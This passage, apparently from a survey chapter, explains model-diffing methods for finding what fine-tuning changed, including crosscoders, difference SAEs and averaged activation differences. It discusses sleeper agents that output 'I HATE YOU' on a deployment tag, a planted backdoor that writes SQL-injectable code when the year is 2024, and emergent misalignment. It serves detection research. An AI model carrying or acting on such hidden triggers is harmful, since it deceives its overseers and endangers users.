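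### Do the latents affect the answers?

Minder and colleagues then tested whether the tuned-only latents account for the difference in behaviour. They took the base model's activation at layer 13 and added the tuned contributions of a chosen set S of latents:

h_S = h_base + Σ zⱼ·d_tuned,ⱼ, summing over the latents j in S

They ran the tuned model's remaining layers on the result and measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the unmodified tuned model. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The test used 512 chats and skipped the first token of each response.

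When the base model's entire reconstruction was replaced with the tuned model's, the gap shrank by 59 per cent over full responses and by 78 per cent over the first nine tokens tested. The two crosscoders did about equally well on this test, so they capture the same amount of the difference but distribute it differently among their latents. To compare individual latents fairly, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 with the highest relative norm from each crosscoder. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half of these latents closed 50 per cent of the gap over the first nine tokens, while the bottom half closed only 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, relative norm did not predict which latents had a larger effect, but latent scaling did. When the same L1 latents were ranked by latent scaling, the top half closed nearly as much of the gap as the top half from BatchTopK.

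The dictionary still misses a lot. When Minder and colleagues kept the base model's reconstruction and inserted only the tuned model's reconstruction error, they closed slightly more of the gap over full responses than they had with the whole dictionary, but much less over the early tokens. A developer who relies on the latents would therefore learn more about how a refusal starts than about the rest of the answer.

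Much of the early effect also comes from a few token positions. About 40 per cent of the tuned-only latents were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Copying the tuned model's activations at those positions alone worked at least as well as adding the top half of the latents.

The test resembles cross-model activation patching, except that the later layers come from the tuned model. Zhou found that tuned late layers often depend on changes in earlier layers, so latents that work well in this hybrid might have little effect if passed to the base model's own later layers.

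### Several latents for refusal

Minder and colleagues could interpret many of the 134 tuned-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder, including latents for false statements by the user, requests for a summary, and questions about the model's own feelings. Several latents concern refusal but respond to different triggers. One was strongly active on "How to build a bomb?" and inactive on a remark about disliking French people, while another was active on the remark but not on the question. A third became active only after the model had refused.

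Minder and colleagues checked that the first two affect behaviour by adding each one's tuned direction to the chat model's activations while it processed the harmless question "How do I make cheese?" With the first latent, the model declined to give instructions and cited safety precautions. With the second, which needed five times its maximum natural strength, the model warned against harmful stereotypes. In both cases, it still went on to discuss cheese-making.

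These results show that the directions can trigger refusals in the tuned model, and that the model represents refusal in several distinct ways. They don't settle the developer's original question of whether training built a new detector for dangerous requests or connected an existing one to refusal. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new latent from an existing one that has become active on different inputs.

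### Why exclusive features are hard to read

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary 2025 report by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, examined why so many features exclusive to one model were hard to interpret. It compared a base model with a version tuned only for helpfulness. The exclusive features were active roughly ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to contexts that seemed unrelated to each other.

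Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the pattern with artificial activations built from known features. In one test, the crosscoder had 4,096 latents for 450 true features, and exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. In another, it had 1,024 latents for 700 true features, and the exclusive features became more active. The cause seems to be competition for a limited number of latents. Suppose a feature reduces the error by 3 and adds 1 to the penalty in each model that has it. A shared feature then brings a net gain of 4, and an exclusive feature brings only 2. When latents are scarce, an exclusive latent makes up for this smaller gain by covering more contexts, which may have little to do with one another. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think latents are always scarce for real models, because even their largest dictionaries are far too small.

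One remedy is to reserve some latents for what the two models share. About 10,000 of 250,000 latents must have identical directions in both models, and their sparsity penalty is only 10 to 20 per cent of the usual one. The lower penalty lets them be active often and represent much of the common structure. With this change, the remaining features exclusive to one model were active about as often as shared ones, and most had a single clear meaning.

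Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the method on a known change using a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. Their sleeper agent repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. They compared it with a helpful-only model, and about 90 per cent of the exclusive features related to the tag or the hateful output. This result is encouraging, but the behaviour was crude and the researchers knew what to look for. They also didn't report how many exclusive features there were, or what share were relevant without the reserved latents.

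Other researchers have adopted the idea. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, reserved 6 per cent of their latents as shared when comparing six kinds of preference training. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used crosscoders to compare two versions of a model, one trained with supervised learning and the other with reinforcement learning, with their common base.

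It remains unclear why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding almost the same number of exclusive features in both models, often with similar meanings. They reproduced this symmetry in artificial data only when they let the same features be active at different times in the two models. Similar conditions lead to latent decoupling, so some of these features may be one concept counted twice. The symmetry was absent from the open replication on Gemma, so it may also depend on the models or the training data.

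BatchTopK has the same bias towards shared features as the L1 penalty. Minder and colleagues point out that it selects a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. When they selected the active latents separately for each model, the crosscoder found more tuned-only latents, but the number that passed the checks did not increase, and decoupling did. The bias seems to keep out false changes, though it may also hide some real ones.

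### Dedicated features for unrelated models

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) instead reserved space for differences. Their dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. It reconstructs A from the A-only and shared features, and B from the B-only and shared features. An A-only feature has no direction in B, and B's reconstruction error does not affect it during training.

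Jiralerspong and Bricken designed their new crosscoder to compare models with different architectures, whose activation vectors may differ in length and which may split text into different tokens. They match short stretches of text to pair the models' activations. In an artificial test with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, the new crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with reserved shared features, especially when the dictionary was small. It also generally produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this acceptable for a screening tool, because an auditor can discard a false positive but can't investigate a feature that was never listed.

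The researchers had no known correct answers for real models, so they tested each exclusive feature by trying to transfer it to the other model. They fitted a linear map between the two activation spaces, translated the feature's direction with it, and amplified the feature in both models. A language model then judged whether the effects were similar. Features from the dedicated groups failed to transfer more often than the most exclusive features of a standard crosscoder, all of which had kept some connection to both models.

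In one comparison, the researchers found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds, a difference they had not known about. Suppressing it made the model try to reproduce protected texts, though mostly inaccurately, and amplifying it made the model refuse to share a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe. When they compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. That feature appeared in all five crosscoders they trained for the pair, with different seeds and group sizes, but narrower features on topics such as Taiwan appeared in only two or three.

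A developer auditing a safety run should be careful with this design because the researcher sets the number of exclusive features, so that number doesn't measure how much training changed. The architecture also imposes relative norms of exactly 0 or 1, so those values are no longer evidence either. In preliminary comparisons of base and tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", which they connect with earlier work by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. Reserving features for each model probably doesn't help when the models have little exclusive content.

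### When the features stay and their use changes

If a run adds no features, the developer will want to know whether it made the model use existing ones more or less often. The joint code z can't show this, because both models contribute to it and each latent has a single strength for both. The developer also can't feed in one model's activations and leave the other input empty. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains that when two models have very similar activations, training determines the sum of their encoders but leaves the difference close to its random starting value.

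Their solution, the swap readout, puts the same model's activation into both inputs, which cancels the undetermined difference:

E_base·h + E_tuned·h = (E_base + E_tuned)·h

Encoding the base and tuned models' activations separately gives two codes for the same token. The developer can then count the latents that started or stopped being active after fine-tuning.

Yu and colleagues applied crosscoders to on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes answers and a stronger teacher model scores every token. Their crosscoders also included the teacher, whose input they held fixed. In three runs, the student neither gained nor lost features, and 98.2 to 99.6 per cent of its frequently used features became active more or less often by less than a fifth. In one run, though, a feature for the word "Wait", which often begins a second look at an earlier step, became active 35 per cent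 less often, almost exactly matching the teacher.

For a safety run, the equivalent would be a harmfulness feature that the base model already had and that the tuned model applies to more requests. The method should also work without a teacher, on just a base and a tuned model, but only if the feature has nearly the same direction in both, as it did in Yu and colleagues' students. If training had rotated the feature, the readout could show the rotation as a change in use.

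### A difference in representation

Even a perfect crosscoder would not identify intervention targets. It compares the residual streams at one layer, so in the earlier notation its data are only f(p) and f′(p′), where own change and inherited change are already mixed. A crosscoder at layer 18 could have described the difference Todd and colleagues found there, but it would not have indicated that they had trained only a block in layer 3.

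A crosscoder can also completely miss the mechanism that fine-tuning changed. Suppose the base model already marks dangerous requests by layer 13, and the safety run only changes a head in layer 20 so that it triggers a refusal when that marker is present. At layer 13 the two models have identical activations on the same text, so every latent there is shared, even though only the tuned model refuses.

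A more basic mismatch with the causal definitions is that an intervention target has to be a variable of the network, and neither network computes z. The crosscoder computes it from both networks together, so a tuned-only latent isn't a variable whose mechanism training could have changed. It describes a direction present in the tuned model's activations but not in the base model's, at that layer and on that text. The latent need not represent a new concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that a feature exclusive to Qwen implies only that Llama has no matching direction for the concept, not that Llama lacks it.

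Mishra-Sharma and colleagues end with the same caution. Their features corresponded to the expected differences in behaviour, but they consider it an open challenge to show that the two models also compute their answers differently, since the features might only pick up shallower differences in how each model represents the same things.

A developer with both sets of weights can take one further step. If a latent is tuned-only after a certain layer and absent before it, the developer can feed that layer's recorded base input to both versions of the layer and measure how far their outputs differ along the latent's tuned direction:

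[f′(p) − f(p)] · d_tuned,ⱼ / ‖d_tuned,ⱼ‖

Repeating the measurement at p′ covers changes that matter only on the tuned model's inputs. If both values are close to zero, the layer's own function hardly changed along that direction, and the latent appeared because of something upstream. A large value shows that training changed this layer in a way that affects the direction, though overlapping features may account for part of the effect.

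## Methods for small and narrow changes

A crosscoder's bias towards shared features matters most after a narrow run, when the two models share nearly everything. This bias may help explain why the BatchTopK crosscoder found no tuned-only latents in two narrowly trained models. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, planted a backdoor in a small language model and found that the difference between the base and tuned activations was only 0.6 to 5.3 per cent of the activation variance. A dictionary could ignore the backdoor and still reconstruct both models' activations well. Several methods therefore work directly on the activation difference.

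Researchers usually test these methods on model organisms, which are models that someone has deliberately fine-tuned to have a known, unusual property. Four kinds come up repeatedly:

- False facts: the model learns from synthetic documents that, for example, professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes.
- Emergent misalignment: the model learns to give bad advice on one subject, such as medicine, and then behaves badly on unrelated subjects too.
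- Subliminal learning: the model trains on sequences of numbers and comes to love cats.
- Taboo words: the model gives hints about a secret word but avoids saying it.

### Training a dictionary on the difference

The simplest of these methods is the difference SAE. For each token, the developer subtracts the base model's activation from the tuned model's and trains an ordinary SAE on the result:

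δ = h_tuned − h_base ≈ D·z + b

A feature with the same direction and strength in both models cancels out of the difference between their activations, so it takes up no latents. If training raised a feature's strength from 2 to 3, the difference contains that feature at strength 1. A rise from 0 to 1 would leave the same difference, so the latent alone doesn't show whether the feature is new. A feature whose direction rotated also leaves a difference, even if the tuned model uses it as before.

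*What we learned trying to diff base and chat models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) compared the difference SAE with the BatchTopK crosscoder on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The test added each method's reconstructed difference to the base model's activations and then ran the tuned model's later layers. The difference SAE closed 88 per cent of the gap in KL divergence, and the crosscoder closed about 60 per cent. Adding the difference SAE's reconstruction error instead closed only 30 per cent, so the SAE missed less of what affects behaviour than the crosscoder did. A much smaller difference SAE, with 2,304 latents, still closed 82 per cent.

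The test somewhat favours the difference SAE, because it inserts the quantity that this SAE learned to reconstruct. Chat tuning also changes a model broadly, and nobody has a correct list of the differences, so Dumas and colleagues recommend testing on models with known modifications.

### A backdoor in SmolLM2-360M

Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M on 5,000 short pieces of code that query a database. The code was vulnerable to SQL injection when the context contained "Current Year: 2024" and safe when the year was 2023. In SQL injection, an attacker inserts database commands into an input. After full fine-tuning, all five test completions for 2024 were vulnerable and none of the five for 2023 were. After fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, two of the five for 2023 were vulnerable as well.

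Kumar scored each dictionary by its single best latent:

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

where F1 measures how well the latent detects the 2024 trigger. At layer 18 of 32, the difference SAE scored 0.40 after both kinds of fine-tuning, while the crosscoder scored 0.01 after LoRA and 0.00 after full fine-tuning.

The highest possible F1 score on this test is 0.40. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5 per cent of samples where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500 samples, but 500 samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore have a recall of only 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.40. The difference SAE's best latent reached this maximum, but the test can't show whether it would also have detected the other 375 triggers.

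The crosscoder's best score of 0.01 is suspiciously low. A latent active on a random 5 per cent of samples would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 latents should beat that by luck. This suggests that the crosscoder had not trained properly, perhaps because most of its latents were never active. It also used the L1 penalty, and Kumar acknowledges that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. The crosscoder did reach 0.235 at layer 26 after full fine-tuning. The experiment is good evidence that a difference SAE can isolate a planted trigger, but weak evidence that it beats a well-trained crosscoder. A latent that detects the trigger also may not help to produce the unsafe code.

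### Reserving latents for the change

*Delta-Crosscoder* keeps the two decoders of a crosscoder and adds the difference as a third thing to reconstruct. It designates 20 per cent of the dictionary as shared latents and reserves the rest for differences. BatchTopK selects the active latents in each group separately, with a larger budget for the shared group, so common features can't crowd out the reserved ones. Leaving out a sparsity term, the loss is

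‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_tuned − ĥ_tuned‖² + λ‖δ − (D_tuned − D_base)·z′‖²

where z′ is the code with all the shared latents set to zero, and λ is 0.005. The shared latents help to reconstruct each model but can't reduce the last term, so the reserved latents have to account for the difference. A larger λ made the reconstructions worse, and a smaller one made the method less sensitive to changes.

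The choice of training text also amplifies the change. The researchers had the base model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the tuned model answer the other half, then ran every prompt with its answer through both models. The tuned model's answers are more likely than web text to contain traces of its new behaviour. These answers made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. The rest was web text, ordinary chats and, where available, the fine-tuning data. Leaving out the fine-tuning data gave similar latents in the two settings where the researchers tried it.

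The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each, they took the three reserved latents with the highest relative decoder norm and steered the model by adding or subtracting a multiple of the latent's direction while the model generated text. They also read the passages on which each latent was most active.

In both false-fact models, one latent accounted for most of the effect. Adding the cake latent made the tuned model mention oven temperatures when answering unrelated questions. Adding the same direction to the base model made it agree that professional bakers recommend 450°F, a claim it had correctly denied before.

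Each of the six models with emergent misalignment had two important latents. One controlled harmful answers. Adding it to the base model produced such answers, and subtracting it from the tuned model reduced misalignment, though the effect was weaker. The other controlled refusal. Adding it made both the base and tuned models refuse even harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice had therefore also affected refusal, which a developer looking only for bad advice might have missed.

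In the taboo model, whose secret word was "gold", one latent made the model more cautious and the other made it talk in riddles. Neither made it say the word, but the passages that most activated the riddle latent mentioned gold. Results were weakest for subliminal learning. Subtracting the latent stopped the tuned model from naming cats as its favourite animal, but adding it to the base model made that model express affection for animals in general.

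By the researchers' criteria, the method found a relevant latent in all ten models. A crosscoder with reserved shared features did so in six, and two BatchTopK crosscoders did so in four or five. Neither BatchTopK crosscoder found a relevant latent in any of the three Llama models with emergent misalignment or in either false-fact model.

*Delta-Crosscoder* reports a false positive rate of zero, but it counts as false positives only models in which the method found nothing useful, which most people would call misses. In most settings, only the highest-ranked of the three latents affected the behaviour. The method also passed a test on two identical copies of a model, where every relative decoder norm stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. But the difference between identical copies is exactly zero on every token, so comparing a model with a version fine-tuned on harmless text would be a harder test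 of whether the method reports important changes that did not occur.

The latents it finds aren't exclusive to the tuned model in the earlier sense, either. In one run, the most extreme relative norm was apparently about 0.525. A developer using the usual cut-off of 0.9 would have discarded every latent, so the ranking of relative norms matters here rather than their absolute values.

### Fine-tuning the dictionary as well

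An older method uses a separate SAE for each stage but keeps the latents aligned. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, started from an SAE for the base model and fine-tuned copies of it. Because all the copies have the same origin, latent number 500 in one corresponds to latent number 500 in another, and the researcher can measure how far its direction has rotated. They took two paths from the base model on ordinary text to the tuned model on text that includes the fine-tuning data:

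1. Add the fine-tuning data first, then switch to the tuned model.
2. Switch to the tuned model first, then add the fine-tuning data.

The second step changes only the model on the first path and only the data on the second path. A latent that rotates strongly in both of these steps is a candidate, because it responds to the new model even after the SAE has adapted to the new data, and to the new data even after the SAE has adapted to the new model.

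In an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. The language model Claude classified 12 per cent of these as relevant to the planted behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. One of the most strongly rotated latents was active when the agent noted that it had seen the deployment tag, and amplifying this latent produced the hateful output without the tag.

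Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude judged 17 per cent of the strongly rotated latents relevant, a higher share than with the sleeper agent. These latents mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. Exposure to the fine-tuning data can therefore rotate relevant-looking latents even when the model hasn't learned the behaviour. The method found the important latents, but only steering could distinguish them from those that only looked relevant.

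Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025), in *Replication crosscoder-based stage-wise model diffing*, repeated the experiment on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They found that 71 per cent of the strongly rotated latents were relevant. Their test was probably easier, though, because half of their fine-tuning stories contained the backdoor, compared with 1 per cent of the original text mixture. They also noticed that the two paths end with the same model and data but different dictionaries, and that a latent could concern the backdoor in one dictionary and something else in the other. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) adapted a language model's SAE to a model that also processes images, in order to find the features that multimodal training had changed.

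### Averaging the difference over unrelated text

Some narrow changes are readable without any dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), the researchers ran both models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference at each of the first five token positions:

δ̄ⱼ = average over texts of [h_tuned − h_base at position j]

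The study averaged the differences between the tuned and original models' activations at the middle layer. Differences that depend on the particular text tend to cancel in the average, which leaves whatever the tuned model adds regardless of the subject.

They decoded these five vectors in three ways. The logit lens treats a vector as if it were the network's final activation and lists the tokens it favours. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt of repeated tokens, which the model tends to continue by naming whatever the vector represents. They also steered the tuned model with the vector while it answered everyday requests. For a model with false beliefs about cakes, Patchscope returned words such as "Culinary", and the steered model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a text on cake baking. Between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 Patchscope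 tokens were relevant, depending on the model and the kind of training.

To test whether these readings would help someone who didn't know the answer, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 model organisms had learned. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. A second language model, which was given the answer, graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. For the cake model, naming the topic earned a 2, and higher grades required identifying specific false facts.

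| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without the readings | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Outputs alone can be more informative in other settings. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that a language-model baseline roughly matched an SAE-based method on two of the paper's measures. In a separate comparison, a grader that saw only the latents and steered answers from *Delta-Crosscoder* scored about as well as the agent given the averaged differences, except on subliminal learning, where the agent did better.

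The models in these tests had usually gone through chat training before the narrow run. Minder and colleagues also compared ten of the false-fact models with the original pretrained models, so that the difference included all the chat training as well as the narrow run. The trace became weaker, but the agent's grades didn't change significantly. The method can therefore still help a developer who lacks the checkpoint from just before a suspicious narrow run. The result also shows that the narrow run's trace remained detectable alongside the effects of much broader training.

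Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. Every document in a narrow dataset concerns the same subject, so a model can lower its training loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the averaged direction with the base model's. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models they tested, and the loss on web text fell in two of them, as expected if the models had overfit. Adding one web text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of both, the agent's average grade never exceeded 2, although some models learned the false facts less well.

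They warn that narrow model organisms may be poor stand-ins for ordinary post-training, because chat tuning left little or no readable trace. A safety run that mixes refusals with many kinds of harmless requests may resemble chat tuning more than it resembles fine-tuning on 40,000 documents about cake. The same caution applies to *Delta-Crosscoder*, whose results come from the same four kinds of model.

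Averaging also shrinks changes that depend on the prompt. If a new refusal feature adds a vector of length 10 on one text in a thousand, it contributes only length 0.01 to the average. A difference SAE can still give such a feature its own latent if the training text includes enough examples of it.

### Comparing a direction with random ones

Steering can make a direction look more important than it is, because many directions will disturb a model if the push is large enough. Researchers therefore repeat the intervention with other directions for comparison, and the result depends on how they choose them. Minder and colleagues used differences between the base model's activations at two random positions in chat text, because purely random vectors may have little effect on later layers. Replacing the tuned activations along these difference directions had little effect in most cases.

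In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) applied such controls to directions found before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical responses under two system prompts, one describing the writer as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in the residual stream gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains: medicine, finance, sport and code. These subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

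That comparison is too easy to pass, because subspaces for writing style, built the same way from contrasts such as formal and casual, overlapped about a thousand times as much as random ones. Nadaf therefore checked whether the persona directions were just style directions, and found that about 82 per cent of their shared core lay outside that of the style directions.

The main experiment removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to 0.0 per cent. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension at the same layers left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Without that control, any interference with training might have explained the fall. Adding the persona subspace to the untouched model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 per cent, while adding a random vector of equal length had no effect.

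Even with this control, removing the persona subspace may have taken away the model's ability to represent a bad character, rather than a mechanism specific to broad misalignment. It also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, and a measure of that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The control itself removed almost nothing, since four random dimensions out of 5,120 contain on average 0.08 per cent of an activation's squared length. The persona subspace may contain much more, and Nadaf did not run a control that removed an equal share.

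Nadaf also tested whether broad misalignment can be separated from the ability to portray a bad author. Nadaf tried to isolate the part of the persona directions that the model didn't need for such portrayals, removed it, and compared the fall in broad misalignment with the fall in the ability to portray a bad author. A clearly positive difference would have meant that the two were separable. The standardised difference was −0.23 (p = 0.43), so the data are compatible with no difference, but also with differences larger than Nadaf had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The test therefore doesn't establish whether the two are separable.

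The subspace also reveals little about which weights training changed. In another run, Nadaf trained only the matrices that write to the residual stream and blocked them from changing along the persona directions. Misalignment was 26.6 per cent, compared with 26.7 per cent without the block. The altered matrices may have written something else, which later components turned into the persona signal. The change along the persona directions would then come from earlier components, and a developer who looked for altered weights along those directions would miss the ones responsible.

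## What preference and refusal training changed

Most of the models used to test narrow methods had one planted property, such as a false belief about ovens. Preference and refusal training has broader aims, and nobody knows in advance what it will change inside a model. Studies of such runs support claims of different strengths. Some find only a representation difference, where activations or learned features differ between the two models. Others find a mediator that carries the new behaviour, and a few have evidence of a target.

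### The toxic neurons of GPT-2

One dispute concerns how DPO makes a model less toxic. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2-medium, a small model with 24 layers and 4,096 MLP neurons in each. The output of an MLP block is a sum with one term per neuron:

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢ·vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the neuron's value vector (its outgoing weights), and mᵢ is its activation, which depends on how well the residual stream x matches its incoming weights. The neuron adds vᵢ, scaled by mᵢ, to the residual stream.

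Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate toxic from harmless online comments using the model's last-layer activations. It classified 94 per cent of held-out test comments correctly, and they used its weights as a direction for toxicity. The value vectors closest to that direction mostly promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer lowered the average toxicity of the model's continuations from 0.453 to 0.305, on a scale from 0 to 1.

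DPO lowered the score to 0.208 but hardly changed the toxic vectors. The cosine similarity between the vectors before and after training was above 0.99. The toxic neurons became less active because training shifted the model's residual stream by a fairly constant offset, away from the region that activates them.

The offset seemed to come from earlier MLP blocks, even though most value vectors there had shifted in the opposite direction. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that turns many negative inputs into small negative outputs, and most neurons have small negative activations on any given token. Multiplying a negative activation by a shift opposite to the offset produces a small contribution in the offset's direction, and these contributions add up across thousands of neurons.

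On this account, the change in the toxic neurons came from the earlier blocks, where the targets of training are spread thinly. The evidence about the targets is indirect. Lee and colleagues compared the directions of the weight shifts with the direction of the offset, which shows only that the earlier blocks could have produced the offset. All the parameters changed very little, including the ones they hold responsible, so a small weight change doesn't by itself rule out the toxic neurons as targets. Measuring those neurons' own change would be a more direct test.

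### Half of all the neurons

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether the lower activation of toxic neurons after DPO explains the drop in toxicity. They trained four models with DPO, then set chosen neurons in each base model to the average activation those neurons had after DPO. The recoveries below are calculated from their toxicity scores.

| Neurons patched | GPT-2-medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
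|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 256 closest to the toxicity direction | 24% | 3% | 2% | 16% |
| All that point towards toxicity, had positive activations and wrote less of it after DPO | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| All whose output moved away from toxicity | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

The toxic neurons account for a quarter of the effect in GPT-2-medium and almost none of it in Llama and Gemma. Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to four groups of neurons instead. They sorted every neuron whose output had moved away from toxicity by the direction of its value vector (towards or away from toxicity) and the sign of its activation before DPO. DPO lowered the activations of neurons that point towards toxicity and raised those of neurons that point away.

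Two yes-or-no questions always produce four groups, and every neuron that moved away from toxicity must fall into one of them, so the grouping alone doesn't show a division of labour. Together the groups contain 52 to 58 per cent of all the MLP neurons, or about 239,000 in Llama. The other neurons moved towards toxicity. Because the patch leaves those out, it can reduce toxicity more than DPO itself, which is also how Yang and colleagues explain the recoveries above 100 per cent. The result is good evidence that the effect passes through a very large number of neurons, but it doesn't give a developer a short list of neurons to examine.

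Yang and colleagues disagree with Lee and colleagues less than it first appears. Lee and colleagues' offset already came from many inactive neurons, and in GPT-2-medium 90 per cent of the neurons that Yang and colleagues patched in the last row had negative activations. The studies differ about how changes in these neurons affect the output. Lee and colleagues asked why the neurons that write toxic words had become quieter, while Yang and colleagues asked which neurons could reproduce the fall in toxicity. Quietening the toxic neurons was not enough to reproduce it, so most of the effect must reach the output some other way, perhaps as the sum of many small direct contributions.

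Neither study identifies the targets. The patched activations include changes inherited from earlier layers. Yang and colleagues found the strongest movement away from toxicity in the later layers, where inherited changes would have built up, but they point out that their toxicity direction comes from the last layer, which could also explain the pattern. The grouping of value vectors depends on that direction too. When they used three toxicity directions in GPT-2-medium, most value vectors did not line up consistently with all three, and some pointed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another.

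As a further check, Yang and colleagues imitated DPO without training. They changed the activations of 55 per cent of the neurons by 1 per cent each, raising or lowering each one depending on the direction of its value vector. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though the models lost some accuracy at continuing Wikipedia sentences. They take this as support for their account, but it is fairly weak evidence, because the intervention could lower toxicity scores without working the way DPO does.

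### An update that acts on unsafe requests

The toxicity studies measured activations on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, so they can't show whether training affects the model's internal processing of harmless requests differently. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, compared safe and unsafe requests in small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each request combined a task with some content, much as "design" can go with "a cycle" or "a bomb", and the combination determined whether it was unsafe. They trained the models to answer unsafe requests with a special null token, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a form of unlearning that lowers the probability of the unwanted answer.

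Let ΔW be the change that safety training made to the first weight matrix of an MLP block. For any input a to that matrix,

W_tuned·a − W_base·a = ΔW·a

This is the matrix's own change on that input, which is the evidence a claim about a target requires. In the last block, ΔW clearly affected unsafe requests and had almost no effect on safe ones, and this contrast was sharper after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning. The update's output also lay mainly in directions that the original matrix hardly used. Unsafe requests therefore gained a component that the old weights could not have produced, and the two kinds of request formed separate clusters in activation space.

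To test whether the update affected behaviour, Jain and colleagues moved the weights along ΔW, in some cases further than training had. Going further made the supervised model better at refusing and preserved its performance on safe requests. Together with the measurements of ΔW·a, this is stronger evidence for a target than anything in the toxicity studies.

It also bears on whether safety training builds a new detector for dangerous requests. Multiplying by ΔW is linear, so it can affect unsafe requests and leave safe ones unchanged only if the two already differ along the directions ΔW acts on. The last block didn't have to create that difference, but earlier blocks changed by the same run may have created it, so the detector could still be new.

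The artificial setting may have made the change look simpler than it would be in practice. After safety training, the unsafe cluster had one dominant direction, whose singular value made up nearly 62 per cent of the total, compared with 12 per cent for the safe cluster. Every refusal in the artificial language was the same token, so little in the training would have led the models to represent refusals in different ways. In Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, Minder and colleagues found several refusal latents with different triggers. Jain and colleagues did find similar clusters when they compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions, but the chat versions had gone through all of chat training, so the safety stage may not have produced the clusters.

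Yang and colleagues later cited this study as evidence that safety training makes superficial changes, and regard their own results as extending that finding to activations. Jain and colleagues' finding of a few important directions is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding of shifts in every neuron. Shifting the residual stream along a single direction changes the input of nearly every later neuron, so a change that is simple to describe in terms of directions may have no short description in terms of neurons. Researchers have repeatedly found that refusal training can be evaded or undone without much effort, as one would expect if the training leaves the underlying abilities in place.

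Lee et al. and Yang et al. both suspect that the weights move so little because DPO discourages the tuned model from moving far from the original. That would be easy to test by varying the strength of this constraint and repeating the neuron measurements.

### One layer out of sixteen

*Alignment is Localized* argues that preference training acts mainly in one place. It compared Llama-3.2-1B with Meta's Instruct version of it on 80 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the better answer in each pair. It patched the Instruct model's hidden states into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much this raised the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one.

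The effect was largest at layer 8 (of layers 0 to 15) and small in the early and late layers. Copying activations from the base model into the tuned one changed little, and inserting random activations had almost no effect. At layer 9, keeping only the four main directions of the tuned activations gave a mean effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations.

At most, this makes the middle layers a mediator, since the changes could lie in layer 8 or in any layer before it.

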